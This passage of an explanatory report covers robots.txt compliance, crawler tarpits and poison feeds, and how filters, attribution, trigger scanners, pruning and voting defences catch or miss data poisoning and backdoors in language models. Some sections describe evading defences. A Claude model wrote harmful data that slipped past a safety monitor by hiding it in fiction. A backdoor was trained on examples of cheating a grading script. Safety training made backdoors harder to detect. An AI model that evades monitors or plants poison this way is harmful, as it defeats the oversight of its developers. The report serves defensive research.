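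16^d tries, which is 65,536 when d = 4.

Someone reading a single site barely notices the delay. A scraper that fetches millions of pages may have to solve the puzzle many times, but the total computing time is still small. If one processor core can compute 10 million hashes a second, it could solve a million of these puzzles in under two hours. Anubis therefore works mainly against scrapers that can't solve the puzzle because they don't run the scripts in web pages. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run scripts either, so a site that gave it the puzzle would disappear from later crawls.

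### Which crawlers obey robots.txt

In early 2025, Kim and colleagues ran a controlled test on a busy website at their university, replacing its robots.txt with a stricter version every two weeks. The original file allowed almost everything. They first asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between requests, then allowed them into only one section of the site, and finally banned them completely. Eight crawlers, most from search engines, kept their usual access throughout.

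The team scored each crawler by the share of its requests that complied with the rules. Under the full ban, only requests for robots.txt itself counted as compliant. Average compliance fell from 61.8% for the delay to 31.4% for the single section and 26.1% for the ban. The score for the delay overstates compliance because many crawlers were already waiting that long before the rule was introduced.

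The averages hide large differences between companies.

| Crawler | Company and purpose | Did the company promise to obey? | Obedient requests, one section open | Obedient requests, full ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic, training | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI, training | Yes | 30.5% | 100% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance, training | No | 0% | 2.8% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon, AI search | Yes | 100% | 100% |
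| Applebot | Apple, AI search | Yes | 44.4% | 4.3% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity, AI search | No | 90.0% | 20.2% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI, fetching pages for a user | Yes | 13.1% | 100% |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's training crawlers obeyed the ban completely, which is the result that matters most for training data. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier, much smaller study of seven AI crawlers. Every operator except Bytespider's had promised to obey, and those six crawlers did.

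A low score doesn't prove that a company ignored the rules. Any scraper can call itself Applebot, and Kim and colleagues found signs that impostors caused some of the violations. Some crawlers also reread robots.txt so rarely that they may have been following an old copy. Each version was in place for only two weeks, and fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked the file again within a week. Such delays might explain why GPTBot complied poorly when one section was open but perfectly under the ban.

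The table covers only crawlers that identify themselves. Automated browsers, which scrapers often use as a disguise, obeyed the ban in 1.1% of their requests. A scraper that imitates a human visitor well enough would not appear in the results. Robots.txt therefore keeps a site's pages away from some of the best-known AI companies but does little to stop scrapers that hide their identity.

OpenAI has since withdrawn its promise for ChatGPT-User, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. ChatGPT-User fetches a page when a user's request calls for it, and OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect training data. But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that if a company trains on its users' conversations without further filtering, text from a site that blocks GPTBot could still enter training through a chat in which ChatGPT-User fetched it.

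### How blocking can skew a dataset

*Consent in Crisis* (2024), by the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit AI training data, described the first wave of refusals. It examined C4, an older training set built from Common Crawl. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, over 28% of the most important and actively maintained sources in C4 became fully restricted between 2023 and 2024. Across all of C4, robots.txt files restricted about 5% of the text, while websites' terms of service, which are written for people and hard for a crawler to interpret, restricted 45%.

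By September 2025, 10.6% of the million most visited sites fully blocked GPTBot, 9.1% blocked ClaudeBot and 9.5% blocked CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. For comparison, 4.0% blocked Google's search crawler. Popular sites were more likely to block GPTBot, and 25.2% of the top thousand did. Only 4.0% of shopping sites blocked it, compared with 9.0% of education sites and over 14% of news and politics sites.

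News outlets rated highly for factual reporting are the most likely to block GPTBot. Among 3,668 outlets rated by the website Media Bias/Fact Check, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55.4% of those with a high factual rating blocked it, compared with 8.4% of those with a mixed rating and 3.7% of those with a low one. By political position, 58.0% of neutral outlets blocked it, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. These ratings come from one organisation, but a separate measure of partisanship gave a similar result. Using data on which sites registered Democrats and Republicans shared on Twitter, the researchers found that 18.5% of sites with a balanced audience blocked GPTBot, compared with about 7% of sites with a strongly partisan audience on either side.

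Such a pattern can distort a dataset in which no page is false. Suppose careful outlets publish a share w of the articles on some subject and careless outlets publish the rest. If a fraction b₁ of the careful articles and b₂ of the careless ones are off limits, the careful share of what remains is

w(1 − b₁) / [w(1 − b₁) + (1 − w)(1 − b₂)].

With w at 60%, and using the blocking rates for high and low factual ratings, this comes to

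(0.6 × 0.446) / (0.6 × 0.446 + 0.4 × 0.963) ≈ 41%.

The careless outlets have gone from a minority to a majority without publishing anything new. A model learns from how often things appear together, so it would pick up more of their emphasis, vocabulary and omissions. This isn't poisoning, since nobody altered any data or set out to change a model. The calculation assumes that blocked and open outlets publish equal amounts, which they may not.

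Blocking also makes real poisoning easier. In the earlier example, about 9% of the text on one disease was false. If blocking removed half of the accurate text, the same false text would make up about 17%. The effect would be greatest on subjects that few good sources cover, which are also where the Pravda network's articles already turn up in searches.

FineWeb has changed in the direction we would expect from blocking. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of its tokens from outlets with a high factual rating fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. The share from sites with strongly partisan audiences rose from 27.7% to 31.0%, apparently as a percentage of text from sites whose audience the researchers could classify. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that blocking caused these changes. Partisan sites may have published more, or Common Crawl may have visited them more often. The researchers did not train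 any models, so the effect on a chatbot's answers is unknown.

The proportion of sampled FineWeb pages that passed as educational rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since then, although the researchers had expected that the quality of educational text might suffer. They scored the samples with the same software that FineWeb's makers use to pick out educational pages.

Old archives also limit the damage. By August 2025, domains had blocked Common Crawl's crawler from the pages that supplied over 20% of the pre-2024 tokens in FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb. But blocking the crawler doesn't remove the copies it made earlier, and developers such as the Olmo team still train on past snapshots. The gaps are therefore mostly in recent text, and they will matter more as the older text goes out of date.

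Companies with money can fill some of the gaps by paying for access. The Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Le Monde allow OpenAI's crawlers under licensing agreements and block others. Developers who rely on public crawls don't have this option, so any skew in the data would probably affect open models and small companies most.

### A shared signal for AI preferences

Robots.txt controls which pages a crawler may fetch, but not what its operator may do with them afterwards. A newspaper that wants to appear in search results without supplying training data has to find out which of each company's crawlers gather pages for search and which for training. Cloudflare (2025) introduced the Content Signals Policy, an addition to robots.txt that lets site owners state how others may use their content after fetching it.

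The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has been working on a common system since early 2025. Its AI Preferences working group was supposed to deliver in August 2025, then postponed the date by a year, according to IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*. It missed the second date too. The September 2026 draft of its vocabulary still carries a warning that the group has not agreed on the contents. In that draft, Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, define three categories of use:

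- AI training means using material to change the parameters of a generative model.
- AI use means giving material to a generative model as input when the user did not supply it directly.
- Search means directing people to the material with a link, and with excerpts but no AI summaries.

An owner can allow or disallow each category, and if the owner says nothing, the preference is "unknown". If two statements about the same material conflict, the stricter one applies. Permission for search also lets a company train models on the material if it uses them only to run its search service.

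The disagreement is mostly about the "AI use" category, which covers chatbots reading web pages while they answer. That is how the rabies story reached DuckDuckGo's users. The August draft had no such category, and the group was still debating it in November, according to *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026). The definition of training is closer to settled.

At the end of October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic went ahead with a narrower plan. Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* proposes that site owners add ordinary robots.txt rules that name a purpose, such as AI training, where they would normally name a crawler. Many crawlers could read these rules with their existing software, and owners would no longer need to keep a list of every company's crawlers. Kelley works at Anthropic, and the proposal has no formal standing at the IETF,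 where anyone may submit a draft. Cooper expects that the lack of formal standing may not matter, because owners could adopt whatever the four largest search and AI companies support.

None of the companies had announced a working version when specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* listed their plans. Microsoft will honour the signal from 1 February 2027 and Google from early 2027, while OpenAI aims to do so in the coming months and Anthropic has begun the work. Site owners could easily miss that a catch-all ban on crawling doesn't count as a refusal of training under the proposal. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports that owners who rely on two older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, will lose their AI opt-out at Microsoft on 1 March 2027 unless they switch. Google will also apply the signal to grounding, in which its Gemini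 models use web pages to support their answers, so the signal's effect will differ between companies.

Cooper mainly criticizes the proposal for having no matching signal for search. Google and Microsoft run almost the entire web search market and could have made it easy for an owner to allow search but refuse training.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, objects more broadly that publishers and large technology companies are closing off the automated access to the web that journalists, researchers and the Internet Archive depend on. This is a strong argument against blanket blocking, since a network-level block or a puzzle can shut out an archivist along with an AI company. It is weaker against a signal that concerns only training, because an archivist can respect the signal and still save the page.

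Keller and Thomson write that preferences "are not a security mechanism" and that recipients can choose whether to follow them. The shared signal will therefore be most useful with companies whose training crawlers already obey robots.txt. It will save owners some work, but it won't protect them any further from crawlers such as Bytespider or from scrapers that hide their identity.

### Tools that answer with generated pages

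Some site owners try to make unwanted crawling expensive or harmful for the crawler's operator instead of asking the operator to stop. They serve the crawler generated pages, while human visitors see the real site. The four best-known tools differ in what they send and what it is meant to do.

| Tool | What a crawler receives | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Nepenthes | An endless series of linked pages, sent slowly, with text that makes sense only in short stretches | Waste the crawler's time |
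| Iocaine | An endless series of linked pages with titles and strings of words but no article | Waste the crawler's time |
| AI Labyrinth | Linked pages of AI-written text about real scientific facts | Waste the crawler's time and identify it |
| Poison Fountain | Normal-looking articles, documentation and code, most of which contain errors | Corrupt a model |

Nepenthes, released in January 2025, is a tarpit that generates text with a Markov chain, which chooses each word at random from the words that followed the previous few in some source text. The result has normal vocabulary and plausible phrases but no overall meaning. Every page links to more pages, each with different text, and the server sends them a little at a time to make the crawler wait.

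The developer of Nepenthes also hopes that the babble will degrade any model trained on it, so the two aims overlap. But the text contains no consistent false claim for a model to learn. The developer warns that the tool can't tell search crawlers from AI crawlers, and that a site using it will probably disappear from search results.

Iocaine, named after a fictional poison, came out in the same month. It sits in front of an existing website and answers requests that match the owner's rules with pages that take little computing power to generate. Despite the name, these pages contain little that a model could learn, true or false. Zhang and colleagues class both Iocaine and Nepenthes as tools for using up a crawler's resources.

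The team measured this by crawling a copy of Iocaine on their own computers. For comparison, they built an ordinary site from real web text, with pages of the same size and the same number of links. The crawl of the ordinary site ended after 395 requests because there was nothing left to fetch. On Iocaine, each request added an average of 4.37 new addresses to the queue and removed one, so the queue kept growing. When the team stopped after 1,500 requests, 5,053 addresses were still in the queue.

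A crawl like this ends only when the crawler reaches a limit its operator set. Setting one is easy, and 1,500 requests cost a large company almost nothing. But a strict limit would also cut off large genuine sites such as Wikipedia, so the operator would have to make exceptions or learn to recognise the traps. The researchers used their own crawler, so the experiment doesn't show how much time any AI company's crawler has lost.

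Cloudflare launched AI Labyrinth, an opt-in tool, in March 2025. When Cloudflare detects a crawler that it considers abusive, it inserts hidden links into the site's real pages that lead to pages an AI model wrote in advance. A person would hardly ever follow several of these links in a row, so a visitor that does is almost certainly a bot, and Cloudflare uses this behaviour to recognise the same bot on other sites.

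Cloudflare said at the launch that it did not want to add to misinformation on the internet, so the pages would contain real scientific facts unrelated to the site. A developer who collected them by mistake would get dull but mostly harmless text. The AI model that writes the pages may still make errors, and Cloudflare was describing its policy rather than the measured accuracy of the pages. Even so, the policy shows that a company can trap crawlers without intending to spread falsehoods.

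Site owners who use Poison Fountain, which appeared in December 2025, pass crawlers' requests on to a central feed of poisoned data. The feed's developer can therefore change the poisoned data that every participating site serves at once, and announced 11 new versions between February and June 2026. The project depends heavily on this one person, who also wrote more than half of the posts in its Reddit group.

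Zhang and colleagues had three people check 322 of the feed's documents for four faults: false statements of fact, broken logic, references to software functions that don't exist, and misuse of functions that do. They found at least one fault in 219 documents (68.0%), with rates of 69.6% for text and 66.5% for code. False statements of fact appeared in 41.8% of the texts, and 57.9% of the code samples misused a real function. The checkers agreed almost perfectly, with a score of 0.92, where 1 is complete agreement.

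The checkers found no fault in nearly a third of the documents, and a model trained on the feed's output would also learn from some correct material. The researchers did not train a model on the output, so their audit does not show how it would affect one.

### What Common Crawl has collected

Zhang and colleagues found 564 generated documents in Common Crawl, but their search was narrow. They started with 173 web addresses from Reddit posts and comments, kept the eight sites that people had publicly identified as serving generated pages, and checked every page Common Crawl had archived from those sites.

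The archive held generated pages from only three of the eight sites. It had saved those pages 704 times in six months, counting repeats. Of the 564 documents, 495 came from the Nepenthes maze, 55 from a blogger's home-made tarpit, and 14 from the Poison Fountain feed. The home-made tarpit had put the same few pages at many addresses, with one page appearing at 13.

The tools' own developers ran all three sites, and the search found no captured output from owners who had installed somebody else's tool. Five sites had no output in the archive. One was an independent installation of Poison Fountain, and Common Crawl had no record of it. The other four had no output because one blocked AI crawlers, one sent only "too many requests" messages, one needed a browser to display its text, and one served normal blog posts.

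The count leaves out two sites that also belong to a tool's developer, in this case Iocaine's. Common Crawl had saved another 4,353 different documents from them, nearly eight times as many as from the other three sites together. No Reddit post had mentioned either site, which suggests how much a search based on Reddit could miss.

The tool developers' demonstration sites are unusually easy for Common Crawl to collect from. The Nepenthes site leaves its maze open to crawlers that follow robots.txt. The Poison Fountain feed answers every request with generated content, even a request for robots.txt, so a crawler that checks for rules finds none. Ordinary site owners have reason to be more careful. If they ban crawlers in robots.txt and also set a trap, it will catch only crawlers that ignore the ban. Common Crawl's crawler respects such bans, so it should never reach the trap.

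This arrangement is fairer to crawlers that obey robots.txt, but it also keeps the junk out of Common Crawl, the archive that many developers use. The poison would mainly reach companies that ignore robots.txt, and outsiders can't inspect their collections. The small numbers in Common Crawl are therefore good evidence about models trained on public archives, but much weaker evidence about a company whose own crawlers ignore robots.txt.

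Common Crawl also seems to have escaped the tarpits easily. In six months it saved 511 pages from the Nepenthes maze, which could have generated endless pages. That is about 85 a month, a negligible part of a monthly crawl. A few generated pages do get from the archive into training datasets, and Zhang and colleagues found one from Nepenthes in FineWeb.

Some activists now distribute poisoned files themselves instead of waiting for crawlers to visit. A tool called Slopinator packages poisoned code as software projects and uploads them to GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Developers collect many of the files in their code training sets from GitHub, so the poisoned code can reach them even if they avoid websites that feed crawlers junk.

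## How well filters and model checks catch poison

Poisoned code on GitHub and junk pages in Common Crawl must pass a developer's filters before a model can learn from them. The filters have to process billions of documents, so they rely mostly on measurements that take little compute, such as length and repetition. A developer can also examine the finished model, but hidden behaviour is hard to find without knowing what to look for.

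### What the filters measure

Zhang and colleagues, who searched Common Crawl for generated pages, also ran the tools' output through copies of four published curation pipelines. Three of the pipelines produced the public web-text datasets FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline (DCLM). The fourth selected the training code for StarCoder2, an open code model.

Like the Olmo team's pipeline, the text pipelines check language, length, symbols and repetition, and delete near-copies. One common rule requires most words to contain at least one letter. C4 also removes lines that don't end with punctuation and pages containing blocklisted words. DCLM finally scores each document's quality with a classifier. The StarCoder2 pipeline removes near-copies, automatically generated files, and files with very long lines or too few letters and digits.

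As with Olmo, none of these steps checks whether a text is true, and none runs a program to see whether it works.

### Faulty code and text from Poison Fountain

Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from the Poison Fountain feed in August 2026 and classified 1,003 as code and 968 as text. The StarCoder2 pipeline kept 93.6% of the code and 95.0% of 2,000 unfiltered files from GitHub, so it hardly distinguished the feed's code from the GitHub files.

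The pipeline didn't preferentially remove the faulty files either. People who checked a sample found faults in 66.5% of the code before filtering and 65.2% of the files that passed. Some simple extra checks would not have helped much, because almost all of the feed's code (99.7%) had valid syntax. Only 3.0% of it tried to load software that the team could not find, compared with 10.0% of the code in The Stack, a public collection of real programs.

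The results for text varied much more. The table shows the percentage of documents that survived each pipeline.

| Material | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes pages, generated from books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Nepenthes pages, generated from web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine pages | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
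| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Documents already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

DCLM's pipeline let through only 0.1% of the poison, but it also rejected nearly all of the real documentation and 98.8% of the documents from FineWeb. A pipeline lowers the share of poison in the remaining data only if it removes poison at a higher rate than good text.

The FineWeb and C4 filtering pipelines both kept a larger share of Poison Fountain's text than of ordinary crawled pages, mainly because only 28.1% of the crawled pages were in English. Of the crawled pages that passed the language check, FineWeb kept 33.2% and C4 kept 46.8%. On this fairer comparison, FineWeb removed a larger share of the poison than of real text, but C4 did not.

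FineWeb's pipeline removed Poison Fountain text for the wrong reason. Its rule about words containing letters accounted for 97.2% of the removals. Most Poison Fountain text imitates technical documentation, which is full of numbers and symbols, and the same rule removed real documentation even more often.

The overall rate of 13.0% therefore hides a large difference between kinds of text. In a sample of 50 texts from the feed, 41 (82%) were written as documentation, and FineWeb's pipeline kept only 1.6% of texts in that form. If the sample is typical, the survival rate r of the other texts follows from

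0.130 = 0.82 × 0.016 + 0.18 × r, so r ≈ 0.65.

About two-thirds of the feed's other texts, mainly news stories, would then have passed. The sample is small, so this is a rough estimate.

Quality scores did no better than the rules. DCLM's classifier, applied on its own, passed 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text but only 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl. FineWeb's classifier for educational pages also scored Poison Fountain's text slightly above FineWeb's own, at 1.21 against 1.14. Such classifiers tend to give high scores to clear, well-organised explanations, which can still be wrong.

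Perplexity is also a poor way to detect poison. Poison Fountain's text had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for FineWeb, so a filter that removed high-perplexity text would have favoured the poison.

### Checking the content itself

A developer could ask a language model to look for errors. Zhang and colleagues gave six models the same instructions they gave human checkers. The models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Three of them reported about the right share of faulty documents but flagged the wrong ones. The models had the most trouble with broken logic and misused software functions, which a checker can only find by following the whole document. The six were small or older models, so a stronger one might do much better, but running it on billions of pages would be expensive.

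Searching for known errors would not work either. Each error the human checkers confirmed appeared only once in the 2,000 responses, because the feed generates new material for each request. The phrases that recurred came from genuine text and code that the feed reuses, so a search for them would mostly find unpoisoned documents.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers use public announcements to identify sites that serve poison, and that they test how code behaves and verify factual claims. A list of announced sites is easy to compile and doesn't depend on anyone recognising the errors, but it will miss sites that nobody has announced. The team's own search of Reddit missed Iocaine's sites.

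The weakness extends beyond this feed. The team also tested poison from three published attacks that had already worked on models, pairing each poisoned document with its clean original. The survival rates of poisoned and clean documents never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points. In some cases, the poisoned versions survived more often because the poison had replaced a brief refusal with a longer, fluent answer.

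### Tarpit pages and the one in FineWeb

The filters were better at removing tarpit pages, but again because of the pages' form. FineWeb's text-extraction software found no article to keep in 1,999 of 2,000 Iocaine pages. Nepenthes pages contain paragraphs with a normal mix of words, so they passed the basic rules on length and symbols. Other rules, or DCLM's classifier, then removed most of them.

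A tarpit with a different page layout can survive filtering much more often. The blogger's home-made tarpit survived FineWeb's pipeline 69.1% of the time. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt its layout and filled it with their own meaningless, randomly generated text, and this version survived 91.9% of the time. When they removed the punctuation at the ends of paragraphs, the figure fell to 16.4%, and when they made the paragraphs shorter instead, it fell to 0.3%.

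At least one tarpit page has reached a finished training set. Common Crawl saved 53 pages from the Nepenthes maze in four of its 2025 crawls, early enough for FineWeb to include them. A search of the more than 443 million FineWeb documents from two of those crawls found one of the pages. FineWeb's language filter had classified the page's nonsense text as English with 98.5% confidence.

The number is about what we would expect. The two crawls contained 36 of the maze's pages, and FineWeb's pipeline kept 3.0% of archived maze pages when the team tested it, so the expected number is

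36 × 0.030 ≈ 1.1.

This agreement is some evidence that the team's copy of the pipeline behaves like the original. One poisoned page among hundreds of millions is harmless, but if crawlers collected far more poisoned pages and the same share survived filtering, many more would get through.

These results apply only to public pipelines. Commercial developers keep theirs private and may use better or worse checks. The survival rates also measure only what could enter a training set, not how much harm it would do. For code, Zhang and colleagues assumed that somebody had uploaded the feed's output to GitHub.

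### Data that passes a safety screen

Some developers also screen training data for harmful content. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether data could pass such a screen and still make a model misaligned, meaning that it behaves in harmful ways its developers did not intend. They instructed a Claude model to write the data and let it practise against a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude succeeded when given enough attempts, mostly by putting the harmful behaviour into fiction and role-play.

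The test was deliberately one-sided. Someone who posts text on the web cannot check it thousands of times against a developer's private monitor. The model that became misaligned was also a small research model, and the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences. The result is more relevant to an insider or contractor who supplies post-training data and can learn what gets accepted.

A filter that examines one document at a time can't detect a problem that exists only in the collection. Research on emergent misalignment found that fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Later work produced the same effect with biographical facts that were individually harmless.

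*Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes another case of clean data strengthening a backdoor. The poisoned examples showed cheating on programming tasks, under an instruction that the only goal was to pass the grading script. A model fine-tuned on these alone gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, close to the original model's rate. When clean examples with an ordinary instruction made up 80% of the data, the rate rose to 16% under the grading-script instruction and did not change under the ordinary one.

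### Tracing behaviour back to the data

When a model does something strange, its developer may want to know which training documents caused it. Training data attribution estimates how much each training example influenced a particular behaviour.

The simplest methods compare gradients, the changes that different texts would make to the model's parameters, as *Winter Soldier* did to create its poison. Let g_example be the change from training on one example, and g_behaviour the change that would make the strange behaviour more likely. The score for that example is

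score = g_behaviour · g_example,

where the dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. A high score means that the example pushed the model towards the behaviour. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to test whether insecure code in the training data can be matched with the harmful answers that a misaligned model gives on other subjects.

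Influence functions, a more elaborate method, estimate what would happen if the developer removed the example and trained the model again:

score = g_behaviour · H⁻¹ g_example.

H is a table that records the curvature of the model's error as each pair of parameters changes together. The table for a model with 7 billion parameters would have about 49 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

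Estimates of how training examples influence a language model are often poor. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed examples or changed their weight. Different methods can also disagree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. This could matter in a dispute over whether an artist's pictures or a website's text influenced a model.

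The tests are also much easier than the real task. In one experiment in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026), 500 of the 5,000 fine-tuning examples, or 10%, were harmful. In the 250-document experiment, less than two millionths of the largest model's training text was poisoned. At that scale, even a method that wrongly flagged only one clean document in 10,000 would flag far more clean documents than poisoned ones.

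Attribution also works only when there is a known behaviour to trace. It could help after someone notices that a chatbot repeats a false medical claim, but the developer of a backdoored model has nothing to investigate until somebody finds the trigger.

### Scanning a model for hidden triggers

Researchers at Microsoft have built a scanner that looks for backdoor triggers without knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour in advance. It is based on the observation that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples used to plant the backdoor (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026, *The Trigger in the Haystack*).

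The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model generate text from there. It repeats this with 510 different settings, and the output often includes pieces of training examples. The scanner then looks for strings that recur in the output and treats them as candidate triggers.

Next, the scanner puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions and computes

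score = average of (γ·A + δ·E + ζ·D).

A measures how strongly the model attends to the candidate while processing the question. In a backdoored model, the question has little connection with the trigger, so A is low. E is the entropy, or randomness, of the output, which falls when a trigger forces a fixed response. D is the log probability of the model's usual answer, which also falls when the trigger changes the answer. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part. A final test checks whether any of the ten candidates with the lowest scores changes the model's answers.

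Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 with a backdoor that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is encouraging, but the sample is small, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 13.

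The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because parts of it often work. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. But an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact triggers, and one backdoor in the 250-document study became less responsive to them during ordinary clean training.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner alongside other defences. The scanner requires the model's files, so a company that rents access to a closed model can't use it. It also works best when the trigger always produces the same response. All the test models had learned their backdoors through fine-tuning, and a backdoor learned from a few hundred web pages during pretraining might leave much weaker traces in the model's output.

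Another team found that the scanner's first step can fail when a backdoor has no fixed trigger phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responded to users who seemed obsessed with a fictional series. The team sampled 512 texts from the model, and only one related to the backdoor. That text would not have triggered it. The team tested only one backdoor and did not test the whole scanner, but the scanner can't test a trigger that never appears in the model's output.

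### When the defender knows what to look for

*ToxScreen* uses about 800 backdoored models to test whether it helps a defender to know which behaviour to look for, such as a trigger making the model comply with harmful requests. The defender has the model's files, but neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model.

The simplest method worked best. The researchers made a list of about 24,000 random tokens, added the real trigger, and tried each entry on about 150 prompts. The real trigger produced the behaviour more often than any other entry in 14 of 28 tests and was among the top three in 17. Three methods that used gradients to search for a trigger never found the real one. Instead, they found strings that made the model misbehave whether or not anyone had poisoned it.

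The simple method had a large advantage because the answer was already on the list. Trying every entry takes

24,000 × 150 = 3.6 million

answers from the model. If the trigger could be any pair of those tokens, there would be 576 million candidates and the search would take about 86 billion answers. It can't find a trigger that has no particular wording at all, like the one in *ToxScreen* that makes a model speak badly of a certain person whenever the conversation mentions them.

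Finding a string that produces bad behaviour also doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. In one model, 97% of the random tokens produced the behaviour, so it meant nothing that the real trigger ranked first. *ToxScreen* suggests treating such a fragile model as suspicious anyway, which is sensible for someone deciding whether to deploy it.

Ordinary test scores also showed signs of poisoning. Some backdoors changed a model's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, by up to 10 percentage points, while scores on three other tests hardly changed. But the researchers could see this only because they had trained a matching clean model for comparison, which a defender who suspects poisoning will rarely have.

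Triggers that depend on meaning are especially hard to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues examined the model's internal activity to try to find which circumstances, such as the prompt stating a certain year, set off a known harmful action. Their methods worked on simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead proposes training a poisoned model further until it can state its own trigger.

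### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Further training can't be relied on to remove a backdoor that scanning misses. Clean training gradually weakened the backdoors in the 250-document study, but Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2024 Anthropic study, led by Evan Hubinger, in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors. One kind, which trains a model on prompts designed to make it misbehave, made the backdoors harder to detect. A developer who then saw good behaviour in tests could wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

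Pruning, which deletes part of a model, has had mixed results. It could work because a backdoor may depend on fewer parts than the model's general abilities do. In *ToxScreen*, deleting half of the attention heads, the components that relate different parts of the input, cut the success rate of backdoors that target refusals from about 21% to 10%. The models also lost about a quarter of their score on a test of general knowledge, which is a large loss for only halving the backdoors' success.

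Pruning failed for backdoors that made answers negative in tone. With 90% of the model deleted, their success rate rose from 46% to between 61% and 81%, while general knowledge fell to the level of guessing. Some of this rise may be measurement error, since the automatic judge could misclassify a badly damaged model's text as negative. Either way, pruning didn't produce a model that was both clean and useful.

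### Guarantees from voting

All the methods described so far can miss a poison that their designers did not anticipate. A certified defence gives a mathematical guarantee that a certain number of poisoned items cannot change a particular answer, whatever those items contain.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) obtains such a guarantee by splitting the training data into parts and training a separate model on each. A fixed formula assigns each item to one part according to the item's content, and the models vote on every answer. Since a new item goes into only one part, it can affect only one model and change at most one vote.

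Suppose 101 models classify an email, and 61 vote "spam" while 40 vote "safe". The margin is 21 votes. Each poisoned item can at worst move one vote from "spam" to "safe", which reduces the margin by two. After 10 poisoned items, the result is at worst 51 to 50, and "spam" still wins. An eleventh could reverse it. In general, the number of added items that an answer is certain to withstand is

⌊margin ÷ 2⌋,

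where the brackets mean rounding down. If a tie would go to the runner-up, the margin has to be reduced by one first. Altering an existing item counts as two changes, because the altered version may move to a different part and so affect two models. The same margin therefore guarantees protection against only five altered items.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger would not affect models trained only on clean data.

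The protection this gives depends on the task. Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answer for at least half the test images of handwritten digits against more than 500 images added to the training data. For small photographs of animals and vehicles, a harder task, they could guarantee it against only nine. Models that each see only a small part of the data make more mistakes on hard tasks and agree less often, so fewer added images could change the result.

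### Why voting does not scale to large language models

Using more models raises the highest possible margin but leaves less data for each. To withstand 250 poisoned documents, a developer would need at least 501 models, and every one of them would have to agree. If the training set contained 15 trillion tokens, each model would get

15,000,000,000,000 ÷ 501 ≈ 30 billion tokens.

At the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards. The developer would have to run all 501 small models for every answer and still wouldn't get the abilities of one large model. Training 501 large models on the full set wouldn't help, because each poisoned document would then reach all of them.

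Research on smaller systems shows the same tension. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), which studies models for networks of linked items, accuracy on clean data fell as the number of parts grew, and the researchers needed extra training techniques to bring it back to 70–80%. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) partly addresses this problem by analysing how each model responds to its data, instead of assuming that one poisoned item always changes a vote. It sometimes obtains stronger guarantees from 10 models than earlier methods did from 1,000. But it covers only attackers who change labels, and the web text used in pretraining has no labels.

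There may be no method much better than voting. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection if the paper's conjecture is true and the voting models learn from data as efficiently as possible.

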